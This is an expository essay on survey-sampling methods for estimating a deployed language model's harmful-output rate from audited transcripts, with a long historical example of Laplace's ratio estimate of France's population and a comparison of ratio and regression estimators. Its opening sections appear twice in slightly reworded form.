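# Using known category shares to estimate a deployed model's harmful-output rate from audited transcripts

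## Counting harmful outputs from a sample of transcripts

The harm rate of a deployed language model is the share of its outputs, over some defined set, that meet a written definition of harmful. A developer that serves millions of responses a day cannot have trusted reviewers read them all, so it audits a small sample of transcripts, the logged text of exchanges between users and the model. Reviewers label the sample, and the developer infers the rate for the whole set from their labels. The developer usually also has logs that record each response's product, language and often topic, and it can count these across all traffic. Survey statisticians have long used known totals of this kind to make estimates from small samples more precise, through ratio, regression and post-stratified estimation. The baseline for judging what these methods could add is a plain random sample, which estimates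 the harm rate poorly when harm is rare.

### What to count

Montaquila and Kalton write in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that a finite population needs a very precise definition before anyone can estimate anything about it. For a harm rate, the population is the complete set of outputs in a stated period, such as every response that one model gave in a consumer app from Monday to Sunday. The audit also needs a written definition of harm and a trusted procedure for applying it, because reviewers and automatic judges both make errors, and a larger sample does not remove the bias those errors cause.

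The frame is the list or log from which the developer can draw the sample. Montaquila and Kalton describe an ideal frame as having exactly one entry for each member of the population and nothing else. Real logs fall short because some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts, a retried request may appear twice, and internal test traffic may be mixed in with real traffic. Missing entries matter most. An output that never reaches the log cannot be selected, so the audit gives a harm rate for the log, which may differ from the harm rate for the traffic.

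The rate depends heavily on whether one counts users, conversations or messages, because a user has several conversations in a week, each with several turns. If 1,000 users send 50 messages each, and one of them sends five messages that show signs of a crisis, the rate can be correctly reported as either 0.1% of users or 0.01% of messages.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published estimates in both units for three kinds of distress.

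| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These are estimates of how often signs of distress appear in conversations. They are not harm rates, since the model may have responded well. For psychosis or mania, the user figure is seven times the message figure, or about four to fifteen times allowing for rounding. The two suicide figures differ in their criteria as well as in what they count, because OpenAI counted users with explicit indicators of planning or intent, but messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent. A small percentage can also be a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If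 the 0.07% for psychosis or mania still held, that would be about 630,000 people a week.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in how one measures them can change the reported numbers a good deal. It also expected that its figures might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed, so future measurements may not be comparable with these. Its detection system trades precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really unsafe) against recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags). To get useful recall, OpenAI accepts some false positives. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The three categories overlap, so one cannot add up their estimates.

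Confusion over units can make a published result unusable. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. These counts support a per-prompt estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled, so the per-response rate cannot be calculated.

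The auditor should also sample the same unit that the rate counts. To estimate the share of users affected, for example, the auditor should sample users. Picking messages at random and then looking up their senders would select heavy users far too often and give a wrong figure.

### What a random sample can resolve

In simple random sampling, the auditor fixes a sample size n in advance and gives every possible set of n outputs from the population of N the same chance of selection. Each output then has a chance n/N of being in the audit sample. The textbook chapter *Simple Probability Sampling* analyzes this method using design-based inference, which treats the population as fixed. Each of last week's outputs is either harmful or not before the audit begins, and only the selection of outputs is random.

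Under this scheme the harm rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate in the population: over many repeated draws it averages out to the true value. Any single draw will miss by some amount, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss. For a true rate p and a population much larger than the sample, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The 95% means that if the auditor drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate.

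In a hypothetical week, a model produces 10 million outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful, a true rate of 0.1%. If the developer audits 10,000 outputs, it will find ten harmful ones on average. The standard error is √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000), or about 0.032 percentage points, which is 32% of the rate itself. In roughly 96% of such audits, the count will be from four to sixteen, so two auditors working on the same week could easily report rates that differ by a factor of two by chance alone.

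If the count is ten, the usual formula gives an interval from 0.038% to 0.162%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives a higher interval, from 0.048% to 0.184%. They differ because, with so few cases, the distribution of possible counts is lopsided and the normal curve behind the usual formula fits it poorly.

For rare harm the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. The 9,990 harmless transcripts that the reviewers read contribute almost nothing to it. Suppose the developer wants a 95% margin of no more than a tenth of the rate, so that it could report 0.1% give or take 0.01%. The required sample is

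n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²),

which comes to about 384,000 audits at p = 0.1%, enough to find some 384 harmful outputs. At two minutes a transcript (again a constructed figure) the reading would take 12,800 hours, more than six years of one person's full-time work, for one week's traffic and one kind of harm.

Estimating a rare harm rate requires a much larger sample than an ordinary survey does because the harm label has a much higher coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). *Simple Probability Sampling* gives an example on student rents in which the coefficient is 0.8 and a margin of 30% requires a sample of 27 students out of 1,251. For a yes-or-no harm label at a rate of 0.1%, the coefficient is about 32, and the same margin requires around 42,600 audits.

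Precision depends on how many outputs the reviewers label and hardly at all on what fraction of the traffic those outputs make up. The full formula multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, the finite population correction, which reaches zero when the auditor has read everything. This correction reduces the standard error by only 0.05% when 10,000 of 10 million outputs are audited, and by only about 5% when one in ten is. For the 10% margin in the constructed week, it lowers the requirement from 384,000 audits to about 370,000.

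All of this assumes the auditor draws outputs one by one. Drawing whole conversations and labelling every turn is often easier, but if one turn in a conversation is harmful, the next is more likely to be harmful too. The standard adjustment, which Kaur applies to test prompts written from shared templates, is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of units per cluster and ρ is the correlation between units within a cluster. With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 labelled turns carry about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

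### When the audit finds nothing

An audit of a rare harm may well find no cases. The usual normal approximation then fails, because an estimate of zero has a standard error of zero and the confidence interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that the model never does harm. The same problem arises in medicine. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Later writers on emergency medicine, it notes, advised using exact binomial intervals instead of the normal approximation.

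If the true rate is p, the chance that n independently sampled transcripts contain no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the rate is the largest p for which this chance is still 5%. For all but small samples, it is very nearly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. If an audit of 10,000 transcripts finds no harmful outputs, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.03%, or three in 10,000, but not that it is lower than that, let alone zero. Kaur calculates that an audit of this size would find no harmful outputs 37% of the time if the true rate were one in 10,000, and 90% of the time if it were one in 100,000.

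The position is worse for a published test set. AdvBench, which is widely used, has 520 adversarial prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% on such prompts has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses to all 520, and that a clean result bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. That bound holds only for prompts like those in the test, so a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between test prompts and real traffic. A random sample of real traffic needs no such assumption, provided that the sampling frame covers the traffic, and this seems to me the best reason to audit logs.

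## Counting harmful outputs from a sample of transcripts

The harm rate of a deployed language model is the share of its outputs, over some defined set, that meet a written definition of harmful. A developer that serves millions of responses a day cannot have trusted reviewers read them all, so it estimates the rate from an audit, in which reviewers label a small sample of transcripts (the logged text of exchanges between users and the model). The developer usually also has logs that record each response's product, language and often topic, and it can count these across all traffic. Survey statisticians have long used known totals of this kind to make estimates from small samples more precise, through ratio, regression and post-stratified estimation. The baseline for judging what these methods could add is a plain random sample, which estimates the harm rate poorly when harm is rare.

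### What to count

Montaquila and Kalton write in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that a finite population needs a very precise definition before anyone can estimate anything about it. For a harm rate, the population is the complete set of outputs in a stated period, such as every response that one model gave in a consumer app from Monday to Sunday. The audit also needs a written definition of harm and a trusted procedure for applying it, because reviewers and automatic judges both make errors that a larger sample does not correct.

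The frame is the list or log from which the developer can draw the sample. An ideal frame, as Montaquila and Kalton describe it, has exactly one entry for each member of the population and nothing else. Real logs may fall short because some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no transcripts, a retried request may appear twice, and internal test traffic may be mixed with real traffic. Missing entries matter most because an output that never reaches the log cannot be selected, so the audit gives a harm rate for the log, which may differ from the rate for the traffic.

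The rate can vary widely depending on whether one counts users, conversations or messages, because a user may hold several conversations in a week, each with several turns. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 messages each, and five of one user's messages show signs of a crisis. The rate can then be correctly reported as 0.1% of users or 0.01% of messages.

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company published estimates in both units for three kinds of distress.

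| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These figures estimate how often signs of distress appear. They are not harm rates, since the model may have responded well. For psychosis or mania, the user figure is seven times the message figure, though rounding means the ratio could be anywhere from about four to fifteen. In the suicide row, the two figures differ in criteria as well as unit, because OpenAI counted users with explicit indicators of planning or intent but messages with explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent. A small percentage can also be a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million; if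 the 0.07% for psychosis or mania still held, that would be some 630,000 people a week.

OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers a good deal. It also warned that its figures might change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed, and that future measurements may not be comparable with these. Its detection system accepts some false positives, which lower precision (the share of flagged conversations that are really unsafe), to get useful recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags). OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The three categories also overlap, so one cannot add up their estimates.

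Confusion over units can make a published result much less useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Anthropic tested 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. These counts support a per-prompt estimate, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card does not give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640 sampled, so nobody can calculate the per-response rate from it.

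The unit should also determine how the auditor draws the sample. Picking messages at random and then looking up their senders will select heavy users far too often and give a wrong figure for the share of users affected. The simplest way to estimate a rate per user is to sample users.

### What a random sample can resolve

In simple random sampling, the auditor fixes a sample size n in advance and gives every possible set of n outputs from the population of N the same chance of selection. Each output therefore has probability n/N of being in the sample. The textbook chapter *Simple Probability Sampling* analyzes this method using design-based inference, which treats the population as fixed. Each of last week's outputs is either harmful or not, and only the selection of outputs is random.

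Under this scheme the harm rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the harm rate in the population: over many repeated draws it averages out to the true value. Any single draw will miss by some amount, and the standard error measures the typical size of the miss. For a true rate p and a population much larger than the sample, it is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

A 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If the auditor drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

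In a hypothetical week, a model produces 10 million outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful, a true rate of 0.1%. If the developer audits a random sample of 10,000 outputs, it will find ten harmful ones on average. The standard error is √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000), or about 0.032 percentage points, which is 32% of the rate itself. The count will fall from four to sixteen in roughly 96% of such audits, so two auditors sampling the same week could easily report rates that differ by a factor of two by chance alone.

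If the count is ten, the usual formula, which relies on the normal curve, gives an interval from 0.038% to 0.162%. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 0.048% to 0.184%. The exact interval is higher because the distribution of possible counts is skewed when there are so few cases, so the normal curve fits it poorly.

For rare harm the relative standard error is close to one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful outputs in the sample. Suppose the developer wants a 95% margin of no more than a tenth of the rate, so that it could report 0.1% give or take 0.01%. The required sample is

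n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × 0.1²),

which comes to about 384,000 audits at p = 0.1%, enough to find some 384 harmful outputs. At two minutes a transcript (again a constructed figure) the reading would take 12,800 hours, more than six years of one person's full-time work, for one week's traffic.

Many ordinary surveys need far smaller samples because the quantities they measure have a lower coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In *Simple Probability Sampling*'s example on student rents, the coefficient is 0.8, and a 30% margin of error requires a sample of 27 out of 1,251 students. For a yes-or-no harm label at a rate of 0.1%, the coefficient is about 32, and the same margin requires around 42,600 audits.

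Precision depends mainly on how many outputs the reviewers label, and very little on what share of the traffic those outputs make up unless that share is large. The full formula multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N, the finite population correction, which reaches zero when the auditor has read everything. With 10,000 audits out of 10 million outputs, the correction reduces the standard error by only 0.05%, and even when every tenth output is audited, it reduces it by only about 5%. For the 10% margin in the constructed week, the correction lowers the requirement from 384,000 audits to about 370,000.

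All of this assumes the auditor draws outputs one by one. It may be easier to draw whole conversations and label every turn, but if one turn in a conversation is harmful, the next is more likely to be harmful too. The standard adjustment is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of units per cluster and ρ is the correlation between units in the same cluster. Kaur applies it to test prompts written from shared templates. With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 10,000 labelled turns provide about as much information as 5,300 independent ones.

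### When the audit finds nothing

An audit of a rare harm may well find no cases. The usual normal approximation then gives a standard error of zero, and the confidence interval shrinks to a point, as if the developer had proved that the model never does harm. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how medical researchers addressed this problem. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that observing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, and later writers on emergency medicine advised using exact binomial intervals instead of the normal approximation.

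If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent draws contain no harmful output is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For all but small samples, that bound is very nearly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. A developer that finds no harmful outputs in 10,000 audited transcripts can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%, but not that it is zero. Kaur calculates that an audit of that size would find no harmful outputs 37% of the time if the true rate were one in 10,000, and about 90% of the time if it were one in 100,000.

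Test sets are often much smaller. AdvBench, for example, is a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% on such prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 without a harmful response, and that a clean result bounds the rate at 0.57%, or one in 174. That bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless one assumes some link between test prompts and real traffic. This is a strong reason to audit logs, because a random sample of real traffic requires no such assumption, provided that the sampling frame covers the traffic.

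The bound also covers only harm that reviewers would recognize. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking, whenever a study reports zero events, how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If reviewers miss half of the harmful outputs they read, the bound after a clean audit doubles to 6/n.

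### What the developer already knows

An auxiliary variable is a property related to harm that the developer has recorded for every output, such as its topic, product or risk score. If the variable sorts outputs into categories, the developer can use the logs to calculate each category's share of all outputs. These known category shares do not depend on the audit sample.

A small example in the textbook chapter *Ratio and Regression Estimators* illustrates their use. A university has 4,000 students, 2,700 women and 1,300 men, and wants to know how many have taken a programming course. A random sample of 400 happens to contain 240 women and 160 men, which is too many men. In the sample, 84 women and 40 men have taken a course. Scaling up the raw total gives 1,240 students. Scaling up the women's rate to 2,700 women and the men's rate to 1,300 men gives 945 + 325 = 1,270. This is post-stratification,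 and it corrects for one accident of the draw, the wrong mix of men and women. It can do nothing about the other accident, that the particular women and men in the sample may be unlike the rest. (For a numerical variable the ratio estimator does a similar job, multiplying the sample ratio of harm to the variable by the variable's known population mean.)

The gain from such a correction depends on correlation, a measure of how closely two quantities move together, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when one rises exactly linearly with the other. High correlations are hard to get when harm is rare, even with a very informative category. Suppose that one topic in the constructed week makes up 5% of the traffic and contains all the harmful outputs. Because 98% of the outputs on that topic are still harmless, the correlation between topic and harm is only 0.14.

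The most reliable shares come from fields that the system already logs, such as product, model version, date, and conversation length. Topics take more work because a classifier has to tag each output. Wrong tags weaken the correlation with harm, but they do not by themselves bias the estimate as long as the same classifier tags both the audit sample and the population, because the developer still knows exactly what share of outputs has each tag. Using the classifier's shares can bias the estimate if reviewers assign topics in the sample by their own judgment.

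A third source is the aggregate usage report. *Clio*, by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without staff reading the conversations. Clio computes some attributes directly, such as the number of turns, and uses a model to extract others, such as the topic. It then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. Clio identified the right category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic transcripts with known topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900, far less than human review.

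The category shares from Clio are estimates with their own sampling error, because Tamkin and colleagues computed them from a random sample of one million conversations on Claude.ai. For a category with 10% of the traffic, the standard error is only 0.03 percentage points, which hardly matters; for one with 0.1%, it is about 3% of the share. Statisticians call this arrangement two-phase sampling: a large first sample that is easy to collect supplies the auxiliary information, and a small second sample that takes more work supplies the measurements. The gaps in coverage are more serious than the sampling error. The analysis left out business customers, and Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. That rule protects privacy but could remove the small, unusual clusters where harm might concentrate. Clio also counts conversations, so its shares need to be converted before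 they can be used to estimate a harm rate per output.

### Last week's traffic and next week's

Everything so far concerns a population that already exists, but a developer deciding whether to keep a model running wants to know how it will behave from now on. W. Edwards Deming, a statistician best known for his work on industrial quality, insisted for decades that these are different problems. In *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975), he calls a study of an existing population enumerative. For example, a buyer who assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what to pay for it needs to know only what is in that ship. An analytic study, such as a trial of wheat varieties, is meant to guide action on the process that will produce future crops.

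Deming's test for telling enumerative questions from analytic ones is to imagine a complete count, which would settle an enumerative question, apart from measurement error, but leave an analytic one open. In the constructed week, if reviewers labelled all 10 million outputs correctly and found 10,000 harmful, the week's harm rate would be exactly 0.1%, with no sampling error. The same count would still be only a sample of what the process behind those outputs could produce. Deming (1941), in *Some thoughts on statistical inference*, had already made this point about factories, where a full inspection of last month's production covers only part of what the same machines might have produced. If each output were an independent draw from an unchanging process, the count of 10,000 would have a relative standard error of 1%, and the finite population correction would not apply.

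That 1% applies only if the process stays stable. Deming held that prediction from past data is valid only once a process is in statistical control, meaning that its results behave like random draws from a stable source, and he cited a criterion that takes at least 100 readings to check. At one harm rate a day, that takes more than three months, during which neither the model nor its users can change much. If conditions do change, Deming thought that only knowledge of the subject, not a statistical formula, could justify applying past data to the new conditions. A railway hauling iron ore could rely on two years of test data for the years that followed because its engineers and accountants were confident, for reasons unrelated to statistical theory, that the same pattern would hold.

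Deming gives the example of the National Bureau of Standards, which tested electrical resistors for their owners. The Bureau could issue a report of how a resistor had behaved in its laboratory, or a certificate predicting how it would behave after the Bureau returned it. In one certificate, the Bureau allowed a margin 50 times as wide as the variation in its repeated measurements, and it could choose that margin only because it had many years' experience with similar resistors. A harm rate with a design-based confidence interval is like the report, because it describes how the model behaved and doesn't predict how it will behave.

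## The ratio estimator in Laplace's count of the French population

The question of how many people lived in France in September 1802 is enumerative in Deming's sense. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace answered it using a sample of two million people and the number of births in the whole country in a year. Textbooks still use his calculation to introduce the ratio estimator.

Others had used the method before Laplace. Deming recounts in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference* that Messance in 1765 and Moheau in 1778 took the ratio of inhabitants to births and deaths in a sample of French districts, then multiplied it by the births and deaths reported for the whole country. In Britain, Frederick Morton Eden put the population in 1800 at nine million, using the average number of people per house in selected districts and the number of houses on the tax rolls. Laplace added a calculation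 of how large the error in such an estimate might be.

### From births to people

In *Sur les naissances, les mariages et les morts*, a memoir in the French Academy's volume for 1783, Laplace estimated the population of France from its births. He reasoned that if births and deaths balance, the number of people alive equals the number born each year times the average length of a life. Earlier local counts had given about 26 inhabitants per annual birth, and France had averaged 973,054.5 births a year in 1781 and 1782, so he multiplied the two to get 25,299,417 people. He also calculated how many people one would have to count to make the odds a thousand to one against an error of more than half a million. He got 771,469 if the ratio was 26 and 817,219 if it was 26.5, and advised counting a million or more to be safe.

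The government later ordered such a count at his request. Laplace, in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités* (third edition, 1820), reports that it covered thirty departments, spread out so that differences of climate would offset one another. Within them the organizers chose communes whose mayors had the zeal and intelligence to supply precise figures. These communes had 2,037,615 inhabitants, and over the three years to September 1802 they had recorded the births of 110,312 boys and 105,287 girls. The rest is arithmetic:

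births per year = (110,312 + 105,287) / 3 = 71,866.33

inhabitants per birth = 2,037,615 / 71,866.33 = 28.352845

population of France = 28.352845 × 1,000,000 = 28,352,845.

Bienaymé recalled in 1837 that the ratio was so close to the 28.75 implied by Duvillard's mortality table that it seemed to prove the table right.

### The supposed million

The last line of the arithmetic uses a suspiciously round number, one million births. Laplace had returns listing births province by province for the 1780s, but he cites none for 1802. He supposes the million, which he thinks close to the truth, and *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, his account for general readers, also presents it as a supposition. When he turns to the probability of error in the *Théorie*, he supposes 1.5 million births instead, without explanation, and gets a French population of 42,529,267.

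Any percentage error in the births total produces the same percentage error in the population estimate. Overcounting births by 10,000, or 1%, adds about 284,000 people to the estimate. *Ratio estimation* (Auerbach, 2021), a lecture that reworks Laplace's data, reproduces figures from the 1801 census, which recorded 903,688 births in 85 departments. With the ratio held at 28.352845, the possible birth totals give very different population estimates.

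| Births per year | Origin of the figure | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 903,688 | Census of 1801, 85 departments | 25.6 million |
| 973,054.5 | Average of 1781 and 1782 | 27.6 million |
| 1,000,000 | Laplace's supposition | 28.4 million |
| 1,500,000 | Laplace's supposition when calculating the error | 42.5 million |

France in 1802 was larger than those 85 departments, so the census figure does not show that the million was wrong. Laplace's sample included communes in the annexed departments of Dyle, around Brussels, and Sesia, in Piedmont. A million may have been about right for the larger territory, but he never defines the borders of the population he is estimating, so we cannot check this.

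### Odds of 300,000 to one

To calculate the error, Laplace imagined an urn with an unknown proportion of white balls. Each ball is a person, and the white ones stand for the year's births. The count in the communes is a first draw from the urn, which gives an estimate of the proportion. France as a whole is a second draw, for which the number of white balls is known but the total is not. With a million births, his formula gives a standard error of about 107,500 people. Half a million is more than 4.6 standard errors, so the *Essay* puts the odds against an error that large at almost 300,000 to 1.

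The *Théorie* gives odds of 1,161 to 1, which Deming repeats, but these odds are for a France of 42.5 million people. They also seem to contain a mistake. Putting Laplace's numbers into his own formula gives about 580 to 1, or 1,161 to 1 if one counts errors in only one direction.

The urn model itself is a much bigger problem. It treats two million people as independent draws with the same chance of a birth, but the count took in whole communes whose birth rates differed. In the figures Auerbach takes from Bru's *Estimations laplaciennes* (1988), the thirty areas range from about 25 inhabitants per birth in Mont-Tonnerre to about 37 in Lozère. Auerbach gets a standard error of 104,000 with an urn model like Laplace's, 404,000 by treating the areas as a random sample of areas, and 467,000 with a model in which each area's population departs somewhat from strict proportionality. In the terms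 of the previous section, the design effect for the random sample of areas is about 15, so the two million people gave about as much information as 135,000 drawn independently. With a standard error of 404,000, the odds against an error of half a million fall from 300,000 to 1 to less than 4 to 1.

Even that is generous, since it ignores any error in the figure of a million births and treats the areas as a random sample. Zealous mayors may have kept fuller birth registers than others, which would make the sample's number of inhabitants per birth too low. The 1801 census has 30.26 inhabitants per birth, while Laplace's sample, excluding the seven areas outside the census's borders, has 28.54. Multiplying 28.54 by the census's own births gives a population about 1.6 million below the census count. Selection could explain the gap, but so could missing births in the census, and there is no reliable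 figure to settle the question. Auerbach notes that the census was thought to be inaccurate, and Deming considered Laplace's estimate more successful than the attempted full count.

Laplace knew that the ratio varied between countries. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he puts it at about 28⅓ in France and below 25 in the old duchy of Milan. Applying the French ratio to Milanese births would have overstated the duchy's population by at least 13%, however many French people Laplace had counted.

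### The estimator

The method does better when the sample is random and the total number of births is an actual count. As a test, Auerbach took the 1801 census as the truth and drew nine of its 85 departments at random. The plain estimate divides the sample's 3,006,654 inhabitants by nine and multiplies by 85, which gives 28.40 million, compared with the census count of 27.35 million. But the sampled departments happened to be large, averaging 4.6% more births than departments overall. The ratio estimate multiplies the sample's 30.03 inhabitants per birth by the 903,688 births in all departments, which gives 27.14 million and reduces the error from about 1,047,000 people to 212,000.

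In general, let y be the outcome and x the auxiliary variable. Write ȳ and x̄ for their means in the sample, and μy and μx for their means in the population. The ratio estimator of μy is

(ȳ / x̄) × μx.

For an audit, y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, and x could be an automatic risk score. In a constructed example, the audit sample has a harm rate of 0.08% and a mean score of 0.016, while the mean score across all traffic is 0.020. The sample contains too few risky outputs, so the ratio estimator raises the estimated rate to 0.08% × 0.020 / 0.016 = 0.10%.

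The known mean must measure the same thing as x in the sample, but it can be old. Dr. D (2023), in *Ratio and Regression Estimation*, uses American farmland in 1987 to estimate farmland in 1992 from a sample of 300 of the 3,078 counties. The ratio estimate is 952 million acres, higher than the plain estimate of 917 million because the sampled counties had less farmland than average in 1987. Using a five-year-old total causes no bias, since x is also the 1987 acreage in every sampled county. Laplace's figure of a million births may not have measured the same thing as the births in his sample, and last month's topic shares may not match the traffic that produced this month's audited outputs.

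### Why it is biased, and why that seldom matters

Unlike the plain sample mean, the ratio estimator is biased, because it divides by x̄, which varies from sample to sample. The correction μx / x̄ raises the estimate by 11% when x̄ is 10% too low, but lowers it by only 9% when x̄ is 10% too high.

*Ratio and Regression Estimators* gives the exact bias. Call the sample ratio r = ȳ / x̄. Then r times x̄ is simply ȳ, which averages μy over repeated samples. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

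μy = (average of r) × μx + Cov(r, x̄),

and the ratio estimator, r × μx, averages μy − Cov(r, x̄). Its bias is therefore −Cov(r, x̄). In a larger sample, r and x̄ each stray from their usual values by amounts that shrink as 1/√n, and their covariance, which comes from multiplying the two deviations, shrinks as 1/n. The standard error shrinks only as 1/√n. Four times as many audits will halve the standard error and cut the bias to a quarter.

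For a large sample from a much larger population, the bias as a fraction of μy is approximately

Cx (Cx − ρCy) / n,

where Cx and Cy are the coefficients of variation of x and y, and ρ is their correlation. In the nine French departments, this comes to a few thousand people, beside a standard error that Auerbach puts at 496,000. Nine is a small sample, and the bias is tiny because births and population are so nearly proportional.

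### When the ratio estimator beats the sample mean

The variance follows from a simple approximation. Let R = μy / μx be the true ratio. Unless x̄ is far from μx, the error of the ratio estimator is close to ȳ − R x̄, which is the sample mean of y − Rx. So what matters is how widely individual units scatter around the line y = Rx, and no longer how widely y varies by itself. With Sx and Sy as the standard deviations, and leaving out the finite population correction,

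variance ≈ (Sy² − 2RρSxSy + R²Sx²) / n.

The variance of the plain sample mean is Sy² / n. Dividing one by the other, and writing k for RSx / Sy, which equals Cx / Cy, gives

relative variance ≈ 1 + k² − 2ρk.

Below 1, the ratio estimator wins. That happens when k² is less than 2ρk, or

ρ > k/2.

If the two variables are equally spread out relative to their means, k is 1, and the ratio estimator has lower variance than an estimate that ignores x only when the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.3, its variance is 40% higher. If the correlation is negative, the ratio estimator always has higher variance, whatever the value of k.

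The French departments easily meet this condition. In Auerbach's nine departments, the correlation between births and population is 0.988 and k is 0.983, so the relative variance is about 0.023. The ratio estimator therefore cuts the variance by almost 98%. A plain sample would have needed more than forty times as many departments to match it, which is more than France had.

An audit of rare harm also tends to meet the condition but gains far less. At a harm rate of 0.1%, the label's coefficient of variation is about 32, so k is small for most auxiliary variables. For a hypothetical risk score with a coefficient of variation of 2, k is 0.063, and any correlation with harm above 0.032 is enough. If the correlation is 0.14, as weak as for the topic that contained every harmful output in the previous section, the relative variance is 0.986, a saving of only 1.4%. In an audit of 10,000 outputs,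 the bias is about 0.05% of the harm rate, which is negligible compared with the standard error of 32%.

### Proportional, and through the origin

Births suit the ratio estimator because a department's population is roughly proportional to its births. A department with twice the births has about twice the people, so on a graph of population against births, the points lie close to a straight line through the origin. A high correlation does not guarantee proportionality, because the points could lie close to a line that misses the origin.

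*A note on regression estimation with unknown population size* (Hidiroglou, Kim and Nambeu, 2016) uses data on 654 children and teenagers from a study of respiratory disease in Boston. Height rises roughly linearly with age, with a correlation of 0.79, but the line does not pass through the origin because height at birth is not zero. The average height is 61.14 inches and the average age is 9.93 years, a ratio of 6.16 inches per year. Multiplying age by that ratio gives a height of about 18 inches for a three-year-old and almost ten feet for a 19-year-old. Judging by the quartiles, k is around 3, so the ratio estimator would have roughly five times the variance of the plain mean.

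The regression estimator fixes this by letting the sample choose the slope:

ȳ + b(μx − x̄),

where b is the slope of the straight line that best fits y to x in the sample. The correction is now an addition. If the sampled children are a year too young on average, the estimate goes up by however many inches the fitted line gains in a year, and it does not matter where the line would be at age zero.

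For a fixed b, the variance is (Sy² − 2bρSxSy + b²Sx²) / n, the same expression as before with b in place of R. The value of b that makes it smallest is ρSy / Sx, which is also the slope of the best-fitting line in the population. Substituting it gives

relative variance ≈ 1 − ρ².

For the heights, that is 0.38, a saving of 62% where the ratio estimator made a large loss. The two formulas differ by exactly (k − ρ)², because

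1 + k² − 2ρk = (1 − ρ²) + (k − ρ)².

The extra term comes from forcing the line through the origin. It is zero when k = ρ, because the best-fitting line then passes through the origin anyway. In the French departments it is so small that either estimator would do.

In a smaller example from Dr. D, foresters want the average number of dead trees per plot in an area of 100 plots. They count dead trees in photographs of every plot, then visit 25 of the plots to count on foot. The fitted line is 5.06 + 0.613x, where x is the photo count. The line predicts about five dead trees in a plot whose photograph shows none, so the two counts are clearly not proportional. The photo counts average 11.3 across all 100 plots, which gives an estimate of 12.0 dead trees per plot, with a standard error of 0.42.

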